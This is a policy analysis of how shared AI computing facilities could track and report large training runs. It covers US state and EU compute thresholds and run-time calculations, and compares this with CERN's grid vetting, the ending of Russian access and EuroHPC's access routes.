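California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York's act uses the same threshold and counts operations the same way.

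Neither state requires a notice that a training run has begun. Under the RAISE Act, a developer must publish a short report when it releases a frontier model and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Before they develop a frontier model in New York, they must file a statement of who they are and who owns them. This filing registers the company, so a developer that has filed can start several training runs without notifying anyone.

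The register opened in November, with a deadline of 1 January (Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). The state attorney general then announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The office that runs the register may add reporting requirements by regulation, so New York could require notice of training runs without a new statute. Illinois has its own law, which starts in 2027.

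The American reporting laws may not last. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override them, but would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). If a facility relied on the American laws to make its users report, that duty could disappear, as it did with the 2023 order.

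#### Where the laws count differently

Suppose a team takes an open model that needed 9 × 10^25 FLOP and trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The EU guidelines would not normally treat the team as a provider, because it used 22 per cent of the original compute and the threshold is a third. New York law counts both amounts, and the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model.

It is unclear whether the team is then a "frontier developer". The definition in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) depends on how much computing power "the person has used, or intends to use". The team itself used only 2 × 10^25, and the developer of the original also stayed below the threshold. On a literal reading, the model is over the threshold but nobody has to report it. A court might well read the two definitions together and reach the opposite result, but an operator can't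 plan on that.

### How long a run takes

The calculation is the same for every threshold:

compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve. With 75,000 H100-equivalents at 40 per cent:

75,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 2.97 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^25 / (2.97 × 10^19) ≈ 337,000 seconds ≈ 3.9 days

| Threshold | Legal effect | Status in December 2026 | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 758 H100s |
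|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU documentation duties | Non-binding guideline for duties in force | 56 minutes | 3.9 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the European Commission | In force | 3.9 days | 386 days |
| 10^26 operations | Californian transparency duties | In force | 39 days | 10.6 years |
| 10^26 operations | New York transparency duties | In force from 1 January 2027 | 39 days | 10.6 years |
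| 10^26 operations | Report to the US government | Revoked | 39 days | 10.6 years |

A user with a tenth of the machine would need ten times as long, so 39 days for the European threshold.

The European deadline seems long compared with these times. A team that books the whole machine a week ahead can finish a run of 10^25 FLOP eleven days after booking, three days before the two-week deadline. "Without delay" should mean sooner, but it would be hard to fault a team that waited until the last day. An authority that wants to ask questions before the weights exist would need to be notified at the time of booking.

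The result also depends on the assumed utilisation. Over the same 3.9 days, the total is 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP at 30 per cent utilisation and 1.25 × 10^25 at 50 per cent, so the assumption determines whether the run is above the threshold. The total also depends on whether the user chooses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, because that changes the peak speed. An operator should fix both assumptions in its rules, or measure them, before the first dispute.

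### Who reports a run by five countries

Suppose universities in Milan, Lisbon, Warsaw and Athens and a company in Toronto train a language model together at a site in Spain. They use all 75,000 of its H100-equivalents for twelve days, or about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The model is well above the European threshold, so someone should presumably notify the Commission.

The operator doesn't have to report the run. The AI Act puts that duty on the provider, the organization that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Owning the machine doesn't make an organization the provider. The 2023 order did put a duty on cloud companies, but it is no longer in force. Neither Spain, as host state, nor the governments that paid for the computing hours have to report the run.

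If the Toronto company alone releases the model under its brand, the company is the provider and needs a representative in the EU. If the team's partners release it together, the provider depends on how they have organised themselves. The Commission's guidelines include examples of collaborative development, but each case needs to be assessed individually. A ministry could also be the provider if it commissioned the model and offers it to the public under its own name.

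The Toronto company might prefer to sell the model only outside Europe. When others build a developer's model into their products, the developer keeps the model duties unless it explicitly excludes the EU market, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A model produced at a European public facility with European money could therefore reach customers in Canada without anyone notifying Brussels.

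New York's definition of a "person" covers groups more directly, since it includes joint ventures and groups acting in concert. The five partners could therefore count as one developer if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and made it available in New York. But the definition includes only nongovernmental bodies, so a laboratory that governments founded by treaty would probably fall outside it, as might some state universities. The civil penalties apply only to large developers, and a research consortium may not have the $500 million in revenue needed to count as one.

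The facility can settle most of this by contract. Before the team uses the machine, the operator could require it to name one partner to make every legally required report and answer questions afterwards. The operator could also send the same authority its own figure for the compute used. Ansari observes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on developers' own figures and have no independent way to check them. A shared facility has an advantage because its operator has metered the machine and doesn't depend on the developer's figure.

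### Research and military exclusions

The AI Act does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Legislators had good reasons for both exemptions, since most research models never affect the public and a university would struggle to complete a commercial laboratory's paperwork for each experiment.

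At a public research facility, however, these exclusions may cover most of the large runs. If the five partners train their model for a study of how language models learn, and keep it on the facility's storage, they do not have to notify anyone. The exclusions depend on the model's purpose and whether it is put on the market, neither of which changes the danger of theft. A thief who copied the weights would have the same capability as one who copied a commercial model of that size.

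The purpose may also change. Two years later the Toronto company might decide to sell the model, which would then require a notice because the model has entered the market. By then the run would be long over, and dozens of people may have had access to the weights. Releasing the model for free would not remove the duty, because the exemptions for open-source models don't apply to those with systemic risk. A laboratory that publishes its weights for other scientists may therefore no longer be covered by the research exclusion.

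Large scientific models that do only one thing, such as design proteins, would probably fall outside both the European guidelines and the American definitions, however much compute they used. The guidelines refer to language, images and video, and the definitions require "generality of output". A protein-design model could help design toxins as well as medicines, so a shared facility may have more reason to know about it than about a chatbot.

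New York exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. It also exempts Empire AI, a public consortium whose members share computing for AI research, which is the closest thing the state has to a shared public facility. California's SB 53 provides for a public cluster called CalCompute at the University of California, for start-ups and researchers (Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

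#### Defence work

The AI Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. This exclusion mentions only systems, while the research exclusion also mentions models, so a lawyer could argue that a general-purpose model built for an army still needs a notice. Few defence ministries would accept that argument, and member states remain responsible for national security in any case.

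A system that also has civilian users is not exclusively military, so a company can't avoid the law by selling one copy to an army. But if a defence ministry trains a model at a Gigafactory and doesn't share it, the Commission might receive no notice of it, even if it is the most capable model ever to run there. The other governments that buy time at the site would have no legal right to notice either.

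The facility could close the research gap by requiring, in its terms of access, a declaration for every run above a fixed amount of compute, whatever its purpose and whether or not the model goes on sale. This would add little work for universities, since the form could be much shorter than the documentation required of a commercial provider. Defence runs are harder to cover, but a workable minimum might be to declare the responsible ministry, the dates and the amount of compute, but not the task. Some ministries would be unwilling to disclose even that and would use a national machine instead. The other members would then have to choose between accepting incomplete declarations and having no military users.

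### Counting across accounts, projects and repeated runs

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes "compute provisioning audits" for American export control, in case the government limits how much compute foreign cloud companies may supply to certain customers. The provider would link its allocation logs and bills to customer identifiers, apply the run-time formula to every job, and add up the jobs for each customer. It would then compare the sum with the total number of chip-hours it billed. If it couldn't measure utilisation, it would use a standard assumption or estimate utilisation from power consumption. Twice a year, it would send the totals to the government or an accredited auditor.

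The comparison with total billing is useful because an operator that left out a customer would have chip-hours it couldn't explain, but it would not catch an operator that also falsified the bills. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as medium, meaning that a sophisticated user could evade it, and say they based the rating on judgement, not a test. They also consider the method fairly invasive and suggest limiting it to heavy users in high-risk places. Members of a shared facility may welcome an audit of the operator but object if only some countries' users are scrutinised.

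Two reports a year are too few for a machine of this size, because 75,000 H100-equivalents could complete more than forty runs of 10^25 FLOP in six months. The audit can confirm afterwards that the records were right, but the operator needs a faster way to learn that a run is about to cross the threshold.

#### Warnings below the threshold

Egan and Heim suggested that providers track accumulated chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a threshold. Providers could do this without looking at the customer's data or code. At 40 per cent utilisation, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 7 million H100-hours, so a warning at half the threshold would come at about 3.5 million.

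A warning at half the threshold leaves the operator about five months to question a customer with 1,000 H100s. A customer using the whole machine reaches that point in 47 hours, which leaves only another 47 hours, possibly over a weekend. Warnings based on past use therefore work when a customer accumulates compute slowly, but are nearly useless when a customer books a large block. For a block, the operator should apply the formula to the booking and ask for the declaration before the job starts.

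#### The customer is the wrong unit

A total for each customer works for a limit on what that customer may buy, but a reporting threshold applies to a model, and a customer's total can differ widely from the compute used for any one model. A large university with 300 projects of 5 × 10^22 FLOP each would have a total of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, although none of its models would be near the threshold. Conversely, the five partners from the earlier example could split their run equally among separate accounts. Each account would total about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the operator would find no customer over the threshold.

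Ownership records don't solve this, because the partners are independent institutions. A warning at half the threshold would help, since all five accounts would trigger it and the operator could ask each partner whether its work is part of something larger. More reliably, the operator could give every project a number and require users to enter it with each job, whichever account they charge. A job that continues from saved weights would also carry the number of the project that produced them. The operator could then add up all the computation used to train a model over its history. Dishonest users could still enter false numbers, and catching them would require some way to recognise undeclared training from its traces.

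If a team makes ten training attempts of 2 × 10^24 FLOP each and keeps only the last model, the operator has supplied 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but training the model it kept took only a tenth of that. The American definitions count the original run and later changes to the model, so the nine failed attempts probably don't count. The operator's total will also include time spent running finished models and work lost to crashes. The operator should therefore treat its total as an upper limit and let the user explain the difference with logs. If the operator counted only the final attempt, a team could keep any earlier run out of the total by labelling it a failure, then continue training from its weights.

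#### Several sites

A user can also split a model's training across several providers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore think that the audits would probably need a platform where cloud companies share information, as banks do to fight fraud. This is feasible within one network of public machines, where each site could send a project number and a monthly compute total to a common register without sharing code or training data. The register would not include earlier work that a team did on a private cloud. The operator should therefore ask on the access form how much compute was already used to train the model elsewhere, and would have to trust the answer or request the other provider's bill.

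Operators need separate records for the American chip export rule, because it limits the computing capacity customers have at a given moment, whereas the reporting duty depends on the total computing work done.

### Who may read the reports

A member state that has paid for a machine will expect to know what runs on it, but users will want to keep their work confidential. From an entry with only a name, a date and a quantity of compute, a competitor can infer that a new model is coming. The technical documentation under the AI Act contains much more detail, covering the model's architecture, its training process and data, and the compute and energy used to train it.

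In the EU, the provider gives the documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. A national authority that needs it for its supervisory work can ask the AI Office to obtain it. Portugal's regulator could therefore request the documents on the five partners' model through the AI Office, but only for supervision. Canada's government could not make such a request, even if it had bought a third of the hours under a cooperation agreement.

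New York's rules are more explicit about secrecy, though they cover incidents and risk summaries, not training runs. The New York State Senate's text of the act exempts these reports from the state's public-records law. Only authorised staff may see the reports on internal use. The office may pass reports to other government bodies after considering factors such as the severity of an incident, and it may also take trade secrets and national security into account. From 2028 it will publish anonymous, aggregated information every year.

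Discretion over who sees the reports works tolerably within one state, but among countries that share a computing facility it would let whoever holds the reports favour its friends. Even the American states have no settled way to exchange such documents. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that New York use an existing platform of financial regulators as a secure channel. Members of a shared facility would first have to agree on who is entitled to which reports, which is probably harder than setting up a technical channel.

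Every member could receive the same short entry for each declared run, listing the responsible institution, the member that allocated the hours, the dates and the compute. This would be enough to check that the totals match the billing. A small inspection staff, drawn from several members and bound to secrecy, could see the full declaration and the logs. The detailed documentation would stay with the AI Office, as the law already provides. Companies might accept a delay of some months before other members receive the short entries, but a government that learns of a dangerous run half a year late can do little about it. Serious incidents would need to be reported to all members immediately.

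The host state's courts and security services can usually compel a company on its territory to hand over records, so the host could learn more than the other members regardless of their agreement. A laboratory founded by treaty can have its archives protected in that treaty. Governments that only buy time from a private consortium have no such protection. The most they can do by contract is require the operator to tell them when the host has demanded the records, if the host's law allows the operator to disclose this.

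## CERN's record of open access and its limits

CERN is the obvious source of evidence about laboratories founded by treaty. Governments have shared its accelerators since the 1950s, and its physicists now use a computing network that spans dozens of countries. CERN asks these users fewer questions than a data centre is expected to ask its customers under US law.

### What the member states agreed

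CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) states that CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The ban depends on the purpose of the work, so CERN may develop a chip for physics that survives the radiation inside a particle detector, even if the chip might also survive inside a missile. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) notes that the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, near Moscow, also limits the use of its results to peaceful purposes.

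CERN's commitment to open publication is in tension with its commitment against military use. Its contracts with companies forbid military use, but its *Technology Scouting and Promotion to Contract* acknowledges that publication alone cannot prohibit it.

Each member state has one vote in CERN's Council, regardless of its contribution, which is based on national income. Most decisions need a simple majority, but starting a new research programme needs the votes of two-thirds of all members, and admitting a new member needs the consent of every existing member. States choose which programmes to join and generally can't vote on the others. A state that falls about two years behind on its payments loses its vote.

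Some less famous clauses of the CERN Convention would matter more to an AI facility. CERN's staff may not take instructions from any government, including the host's. A member state may withhold information if it thinks disclosure would harm its security, so it could warn CERN about a user and refuse to explain why. Auditors examine the accounts, but the Convention provides for no inspectors of the experiments. The founders probably saw little need for them, since a weapons project would be hard to hide from foreign colleagues in a laboratory that has to publish its results. An AI facility with closed commercial projects would lack this informal inspection.

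### From an institute to a computing job

Suppose a doctoral student in Milan joins CMS, one of the four main experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Each experiment is a collaboration of many institutes that build and run a detector together, and the student can join because her university is a member. She will analyse data on the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG), which links 165 sites in 42 countries, with more than a million processor cores, according to WLCG.

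According to a WLCG working group, the student registers with CERN's Users' Office and the experiment's secretariat, which verify her identity and affiliation with the experiment, and CERN then enters her in its personnel database. In *Joining the US ATLAS VO*, Brookhaven National Laboratory tells American users of ATLAS, another of the experiments, to allow up to a week for this.

Next she obtains a certificate, a digital file that proves her identity, from an issuer that meets the standards of an international federation. She uses it to apply for membership of the experiment's "virtual organisation", its list of authorised grid users. Her email address must match the personnel record, and a manager in the experiment must approve her. She can then send jobs to computing centres whose staff do not know her.

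The grid is now replacing certificates with tokens, which are temporary digital passes. Researchers found certificates hard to manage, and commercial software increasingly uses other methods, according to Bockelman, Ceccanti and colleagues (2020) in *WLCG Authorisation from X.509 to Tokens*. The change also affects what a computing centre learns about its users. In the CMS system, a token shows what its holder may do but not who the holder is, according to *CMS Token Transition* (2025). A sample token from the ALICE experiment, in a presentation by WLCG (2024), identifies the holder only by a string of letters and digits. It lets the holder create, read, change and cancel jobs through two gateways at one site for four days.

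Tokens that do not name the user protect privacy, but a centre that notices a suspicious job may have to ask the experiment who sent it. An operator legally required to identify every end user could use such tokens only if the experiment answered quickly and kept good records.

#### A route for outsiders

People without an institute can use a narrower route. *Open Science with the LHCb Ntupling Service* (Aidala, Buchar and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where outsiders can order custom extracts of data from LHCb, the remaining large experiment. They can log in with a Google or Facebook account, so CERN may know very little about them. But they can't submit code. They choose data and settings in a form, and the service writes the program. A member of the LHCb team inspects each request before a small trial run and again before the full run.

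The service received about 100 requests in its first six months, or roughly four a week. A small team can read that many requests, but it can't read every job on a large general-purpose machine. The division of labour could still suit the top layer of a Gigafactory, where users only run finished models. Strict limits on what users can run make a weak identity check more tolerable.

### Rules and misuse

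CERN's computing rules date from October 2000. *Operational Circular No. 5 (Rev.1)* replaced the original text but made only editorial changes. CERN's *Computer security* article on the rules explains that staff and visitors may use the computers privately if the use is lawful, takes negligible resources and has no political or commercial purpose. CERN monitors compliance automatically. It tells users that the managers of a service can withdraw access from anyone who breaks the service's rules.

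CERN's *Computer security* article on private use of computing power describes one user who ran about a hundred virtual machines (simulated computers) for a personal programming project and others who mined cryptocurrencies. In a more serious case, an attacker used a colleague's identity to request 5,000 virtual machines, and the size of the request set off an alarm.

According to CERN's *Computer Security* article on misconduct, Bitcoin mining on the grid led to a formal investigation of at least one person, while people who sabotaged a colleague's work or planted back doors lost their jobs. In a case involving social media posts, CERN took disciplinary action together with the offenders' home institutions. Admitting people through institutes helps with enforcement because an employer can impose penalties that a computing centre can't.

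CERN wrote these articles to warn its users, so they describe people it caught. It claims that the cryptocurrency miners all attracted attention immediately. However, the grid's security officer reported in *WLCG Security* (Luna, 2025) that attackers who also wanted to mine cryptocurrency had entered one site through a default password on its management hardware and had months to work before the site dealt with them. Luna also reported that stolen and lost credentials were common, which is a problem for any system that checks people once and then trusts their credentials.

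### Who decides how much computing an experiment gets

The student's experiment requests computing time for all its members, so she doesn't apply herself. A scrutiny group compares the request with the experiment's approved physics programme. In autumn 2023 the group had eleven members, two from CERN and the rest from Europe and North America (Allton, Christakoglou and colleagues, *Autumn 2023 Report of the Computing Resources Scrutiny Group*, 2023).

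The group makes recommendations to a review board, where the funding agencies meet the managements of CERN and the experiments, according to WLCG's *Collaboration Board (CB)*. The board meets every April and October. The agencies pledge capacity at their own computing centres, and a new centre must state its pledge when it prepares to join, according to WLCG's *New MoU Preparation*.

This procedure is better than ordinary customer screening at judging whether the amount of computing fits the purpose. The operator in the Lisbon example had to decide alone whether a start-up needed 1,000 H100s for three months. At CERN, reviewers from several of the funding countries, who understand the work, consider that question. But they review four experiments with programmes that last for years, while a Gigafactory might have hundreds of unrelated customers. They also review only totals, so they would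 never see the student's individual jobs.

### Vouching compared with KYC

The grid works because its sites accept checks made by other organisations. A student's home institute vouches for her identity and employment, and her experiment vouches that she needs the computers for its physics. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2015) of EGI, the European body that coordinates much of the grid, allows only work that fits the goals of whoever granted access. Under EGI's *Assessment Community IDvetting adequacy*, the certificate issuer and the research community or infrastructure must together provide enough assurance of identity, so an experiment that checks identity carefully can make up for an issuer that checks less.

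The draft of EGI's *Virtual Organisation Membership Management Policy* sets out what an experiment has to check. The table compares this system with KYC.

| | KYC at a compute provider | CERN's grid |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The provider checks documents | CERN and the experiment check identity and affiliation |
| Ownership | The provider traces the customer's owners | The membership policy has no such check |
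| Purpose | The customer explains it and the provider judges whether it is plausible | The experiment confirms that the work belongs to its programme |
| Later checks | After changes in ownership or use | At least every 12 months, and when an affiliation ends |
| Suspension | The provider closes the account | The experiment suspends the member, often at the request of grid security staff |

The lack of an ownership check does little harm at CERN, where nearly all sponsors are universities and public laboratories, but it would be a serious gap at a facility with commercial users. The Lisbon start-up would probably not get onto CERN's grid, because no experiment would sponsor it. But if one did, nobody would have to trace the start-up's ownership through the Luxembourg holding company to the part-owner in Shenzhen.

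An experiment also has good reasons to be strict with its members, because a member who mines Bitcoin wastes computing that the experiment needs, and EGI can suspend the whole experiment if its membership managers don't respond. A government that buys Gigafactory hours to help its own companies has less reason to doubt them. Vouching would work better at a Gigafactory if a sponsor lost some of its own hours after sponsoring a dishonest user.

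EGI lets experiments register automated processes as members if a named person takes responsibility for each one. An AI facility could apply the same rule to software agents that submit jobs, but it would need to keep records for longer than EGI allows. EGI requires an experiment to log who approved or refused each membership request, but lets it keep logs with personal registration data for only a year. If the Toronto company in the earlier example decided to sell its model two years after training, the logs of who had joined the project would already have been deleted.

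WLCG's *Security Contacts* dates the membership policy to July 2010, and Luna considers some of the grid's policies probably outdated.

### Equipment under export control

CERN is subject to export law despite being a treaty organisation. Its *Meyrin_exp_US*, a set of instructions for its electronics teams, requires Swiss authorisation to ship controlled parts permanently to any country or temporarily outside the EU. The sender looks up the part's American control number and, for radiation-tolerant chips, declares that nobody will use them in missiles.

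The licence a shipment needs depends on its destination. CERN has a general Swiss licence for 29 countries, including the United States, Turkey and Ukraine. A second licence covers temporary shipments of radiation-tolerant chips to other countries, and the Swiss authorities may demand proof that the chips came back. This second licence excludes countries under Swiss sanctions as well as Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Georgia, Armenia and Moldova, presumably because goods sent there could be re-exported to Russia. Most other shipments need an end-user certificate and a separate licence. Some parts also need an American licence.

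Much of this depends on the sender's honesty. On a CERN form (2018) for goods that need no permit, the technically responsible person certifies that they compared the goods with the control lists. That person knows the equipment best but usually also wants the shipment to leave.

The procedure would suit an AI facility's spare parts and old chips, which are also shipped, but it wouldn't help screen remote users, who receive no shipments. According to the University of Geneva's *Export Control*, Swiss sanctions lists can also include research institutions and individual researchers. The grid's membership policy doesn't mention checking applicants against such lists, though CERN may do this when it registers them. The Council restricted Russia and Belarus through their cooperation agreements, which affected whole groups of institutes.

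### Russia and Belarus

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN, several hundred of them from JINR, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Russia was an observer at CERN, not a member. CERN (2023) explains that cooperation agreements normally run for five years and renew themselves unless one side gives six months' notice. The table also draws on CERN Courier's *Council decides new measures for Russia and Belarus* (2022) and All About Industries' *When Does Scientific Neutrality Give Way to Political Responsibility?*

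| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | The Council suspends Russia's observer status and rules out new collaborations with Russia and Belarus |
| June 2022 | The Council announces that it intends to end both agreements when they expire |
| Spring 2023 | The experiments decide to leave Russian institutes out of their author lists |
| December 2023 | The Council confirms that it will not renew the agreements |
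| 27 June 2024 | Cooperation with Belarus ends |
| 30 November 2024 | Cooperation with Russia ends |

Shortly before its agreement with Russia expired, CERN expected the expiry to affect some 500 scientists, and about 15 Belarusians had reportedly already lost access (Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties* (2024)). About 90 scientists found positions at European or American institutes and could stay. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses. CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year towards running costs, plus equipment and other contributions worth 50 million francs.

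The Council excluded institutes, not nationalities, so a Russian physicist who moved to a German university could continue working at CERN. This was humane, and it suited the Council's aim of ending official ties with a state at war. It would make less sense if the aim were to keep dangerous know-how from spreading, because people who change employers keep their knowledge and perhaps their friends.

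#### The exception for Dubna

The Council left CERN's separate agreement with JINR in force. As of late 2024, JINR scientists could finish existing work but couldn't start new joint projects, and nobody new could join.

The argument for treating JINR separately is that it is an international organisation with 16 member countries. But Russia supplies nearly 80 per cent of its budget and 93 per cent of its employees. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on ATLAS, told Physics Today that JINR works with at least 78 Russian institutes that are under sanctions for acquiring, or trying to acquire, goods for the Russian military. Hannes Jung, a retired particle physicist on CMS, defended the link as a channel of communication.

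Both descriptions of JINR can be accurate, so the Council had to choose which mattered more. An AI facility would face the same choice whenever a user belonged to an international body that one country dominated. The American chip rule is based on headquarters and ultimate parents, and the European conditions are based on control, but neither was designed for an organisation that belongs to 16 governments.

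#### How quickly access ended

Russia's cooperation agreement with CERN ended 33 months after the invasion of Ukraine. Fabiola Gianotti, then CERN's director-general, said in 2022 that the Council was "leaving the door ajar", according to Research Professional News' *Cooperation agreements will not be renewed after 2024 expiry*. A physics laboratory could tolerate the delay, which gave the experiments time to hand over tasks. In the same period, however, an AI facility with 75,000 H100-equivalents could complete about 250 training runs of 10^25 FLOP each. Such a facility would need the right to suspend a country's users within hours, even if the members then took months to decide whether to end the partnership.

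Russia's case also sets no precedent for removing a co-owner. CERN's members can expel a state by a two-thirds vote if it fails to fulfil its obligations under the Convention, but invading a neighbour is not obviously such a failure. Because Russia was only an observer, the Council never had to decide whether it is.

### How far the analogy holds

CERN's grid is a poor place to train a frontier model. If each of its million processor cores performs 100 billion operations per second, a rough figure for a modern server, the whole grid matches about 100 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, it would need about eight years to perform 10^25 FLOP. The grid's real speed could be several times higher, but its cores would still be scattered over 42 countries and badly connected for a single training run. Anyone who wanted to train a dangerous model had little reason to deceive CERN, so the absence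 of such a case is almost no evidence of how well its screening works.

Misuse is also easier to recognise at CERN. The experiments run a limited range of physics programs, so cryptocurrency mining stands out, and a request as large as 5,000 virtual machines is suspicious. At a general AI facility, a request for 5,000 chips would be ordinary, and two companies could run nearly identical training software, one to build a translation tool and the other to find weaknesses in power grids.

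CERN's users mostly take away measurements of particle collisions, which have little military use and which CERN wants others to reuse. An AI company would leave with model weights that people can use immediately, for good or harm, and it would usually want to keep them private. A committee could approve AI projects in advance, as committees do for physics experiments. But companies would then have to reveal their plans to people from rival countries, and many would rent private machines instead.

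Copying the Convention's duty to publish would therefore require an AI facility to release its model weights, which it needs to protect, if weights count as research results. Without the duty, members would lose the openness that allows CERN to operate without inspectors. The facility could publish its methods and safety tests and keep the weights secret, but its members would then need another way to check what it had trained.

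CERN shows that governments can fund a shared laboratory for seventy years while renouncing military work there, that computing centres in dozens of countries can run jobs for strangers whom others have vouched for, and that a shared laboratory can cut off a large partner and keep working. But one case can't show how often such arrangements fail, because that would require a count of all the attempts, including the forgotten ones. It is also unclear how much of CERN's success is due to its Convention and how much to the fact that a giant particle accelerator is too expensive for most countries to build alone. Companies already build AI data centres on their own, so the members of a shared one would find it much easier to leave.

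## The record of supercomputers shared between countries

Europe's shared supercomputers run climate models, drug design, crash simulations and a growing amount of AI for both universities and companies. Their operators therefore face a problem closer to that of a shared AI facility than CERN's reviewers do, who judge four experiments in one science. Wood (2025), in *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*, reports that EuroHPC JU has awarded about 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects since its first machines opened to users in December 2021. A node is one server, and in the newer machines it usually holds four AI chips.

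### Who may apply to EuroHPC

The Council of the European Union's 2021 regulation on EuroHPC JU, published on EUR-Lex, opens the EU's share of each machine to users "residing, established or located" in a member state or an associated country (one outside the EU that takes part in certain EU research or digital programmes). Because the test is location, a Chinese physicist working in Milan passes it, and so does the European subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker. The articles on access, as adopted in 2021, contain no test of who owns or controls the user, so nobody would need to discover that the Lisbon start-up has a part-owner in Shenzhen. The Council used almost the same wording in 2026 for the EU's time at Gigafactories, although there the operator will also have to screen end users.

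The list of eligible countries depends on when EuroHPC JU acquired the machine. For the older machines, it includes 44 countries and territories, among them Israel, Tunisia, Armenia, Georgia and Moldova. CERN's general Swiss licences don't let it send radiation-tolerant chips to the last three of these, even temporarily. Scientists there can still apply to compute in Finland or Italy, because renting time on a chip has never been treated like shipping one. Canada isn't on the list, so the Toronto company in the earlier example would need an exception. The Governing Board, which represents the EU and the participating states, can admit users from any country if it considers this justified.

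The regulation also favours giving access to countries that offer it in return. CORDIS's *EU-Japan Partnership*, a call for research proposals, plans for Japanese researchers to use three European machines and European researchers to use Japan's Fugaku, under each machine's own access policy.

All of this applies only to the EU's share, which is at most half of a large machine and 35 per cent of a medium-sized one. The host state, or the group of states that paid for the machine, gets the rest and can distribute it under its own rules. An applicant whom EuroHPC JU refuses could therefore apply for the host's share of the same machine. ECMWF, the European weather centre, also divides time on its machine into national shares. Its members mostly want to study weather and climate, so an unrelated project would be easy to spot.

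Host centres can set stricter eligibility rules than EuroHPC JU, even for the EU's share. Cineca's *EuroHPC Projects*, a guide by the Italian centre that runs the Leonardo supercomputer, warns applicants that centres may add their own eligibility restrictions. A federation with a single application form can therefore have different eligibility rules at different centres.

### From application to award

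The Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe (PRACE), an older association of computing centres, organised EuroHPC JU's proposal reviews until the end of 2022. PRACE had run similar reviews since 2010, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. EuroHPC JU now runs its own reviews. For ordinary large projects, a committee of scientists and engineers ranks the proposals by scientific and technical excellence, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for Regular Access Mode* (2025). The Governing Board then approves the selection, which gives the participating governments a chance to object.

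AI projects have their own access routes to EuroHPC JU's supercomputers. Bas and Acelas described a 20 per cent limit on these routes in 2024, but EuroHPC JU revised its access policy in April 2025. The *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) now allows up to 30 per cent of EuroHPC JU's computing time for industrial AI and up to 25 per cent for AI in science, so AI could take more than half.

The table shows the largest award on each main access route. Most of the award data comes from *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025), an overview by IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre. The compute figures are based on four H100s per node, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, so they are too high for Europe's older machines.

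| Route | Largest award | Training compute, roughly | Time to decision | Basis of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground (industry) | 5,000 chip-hours | 7 × 10^21 FLOP | 2 working days | Technical check |
| Fast Lane (industry) | 50,000 chip-hours | 7 × 10^22 FLOP | 4 working days | Technical check |
| AI for Science | 90,000 node-hours | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 1 month | Review by AI and technical experts |
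| Regular, on JUPITER | 220,000 node-hours | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 months | Review by scientific and technical experts |
| Large Scale (industry) | 2.4 million chip-hours | 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 weeks | Review by an industry group |
| Extreme Scale | 3 million node-hours | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 months | Review by scientific and technical experts |

A project could reach 10^25 FLOP only with an Extreme Scale award of at least 1.76 million node-hours on a machine as modern as JUPITER. Typical awards are much smaller, averaging about 62,000 node-hours by Wood's totals. That would be 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP if every node had four H100s, but many nodes have no AI chips. By November 2024, EuroHPC JU had awarded about 90 million node-hours through its three main calls, including about 1 million through the call for AI and data-intensive applications. The reviewers' experience is therefore mostly with simulations,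 and they have seen hardly any training runs near the frontier.

The length of the review has little to do with the amount of compute. A company can get 2.4 million chip-hours after two weeks, while a university that wants about a third as much on JUPITER waits four months. This is presumably because start-ups can't wait, which is a reasonable concern, but it means that the largest awards reserved for AI get one of the shorter reviews.

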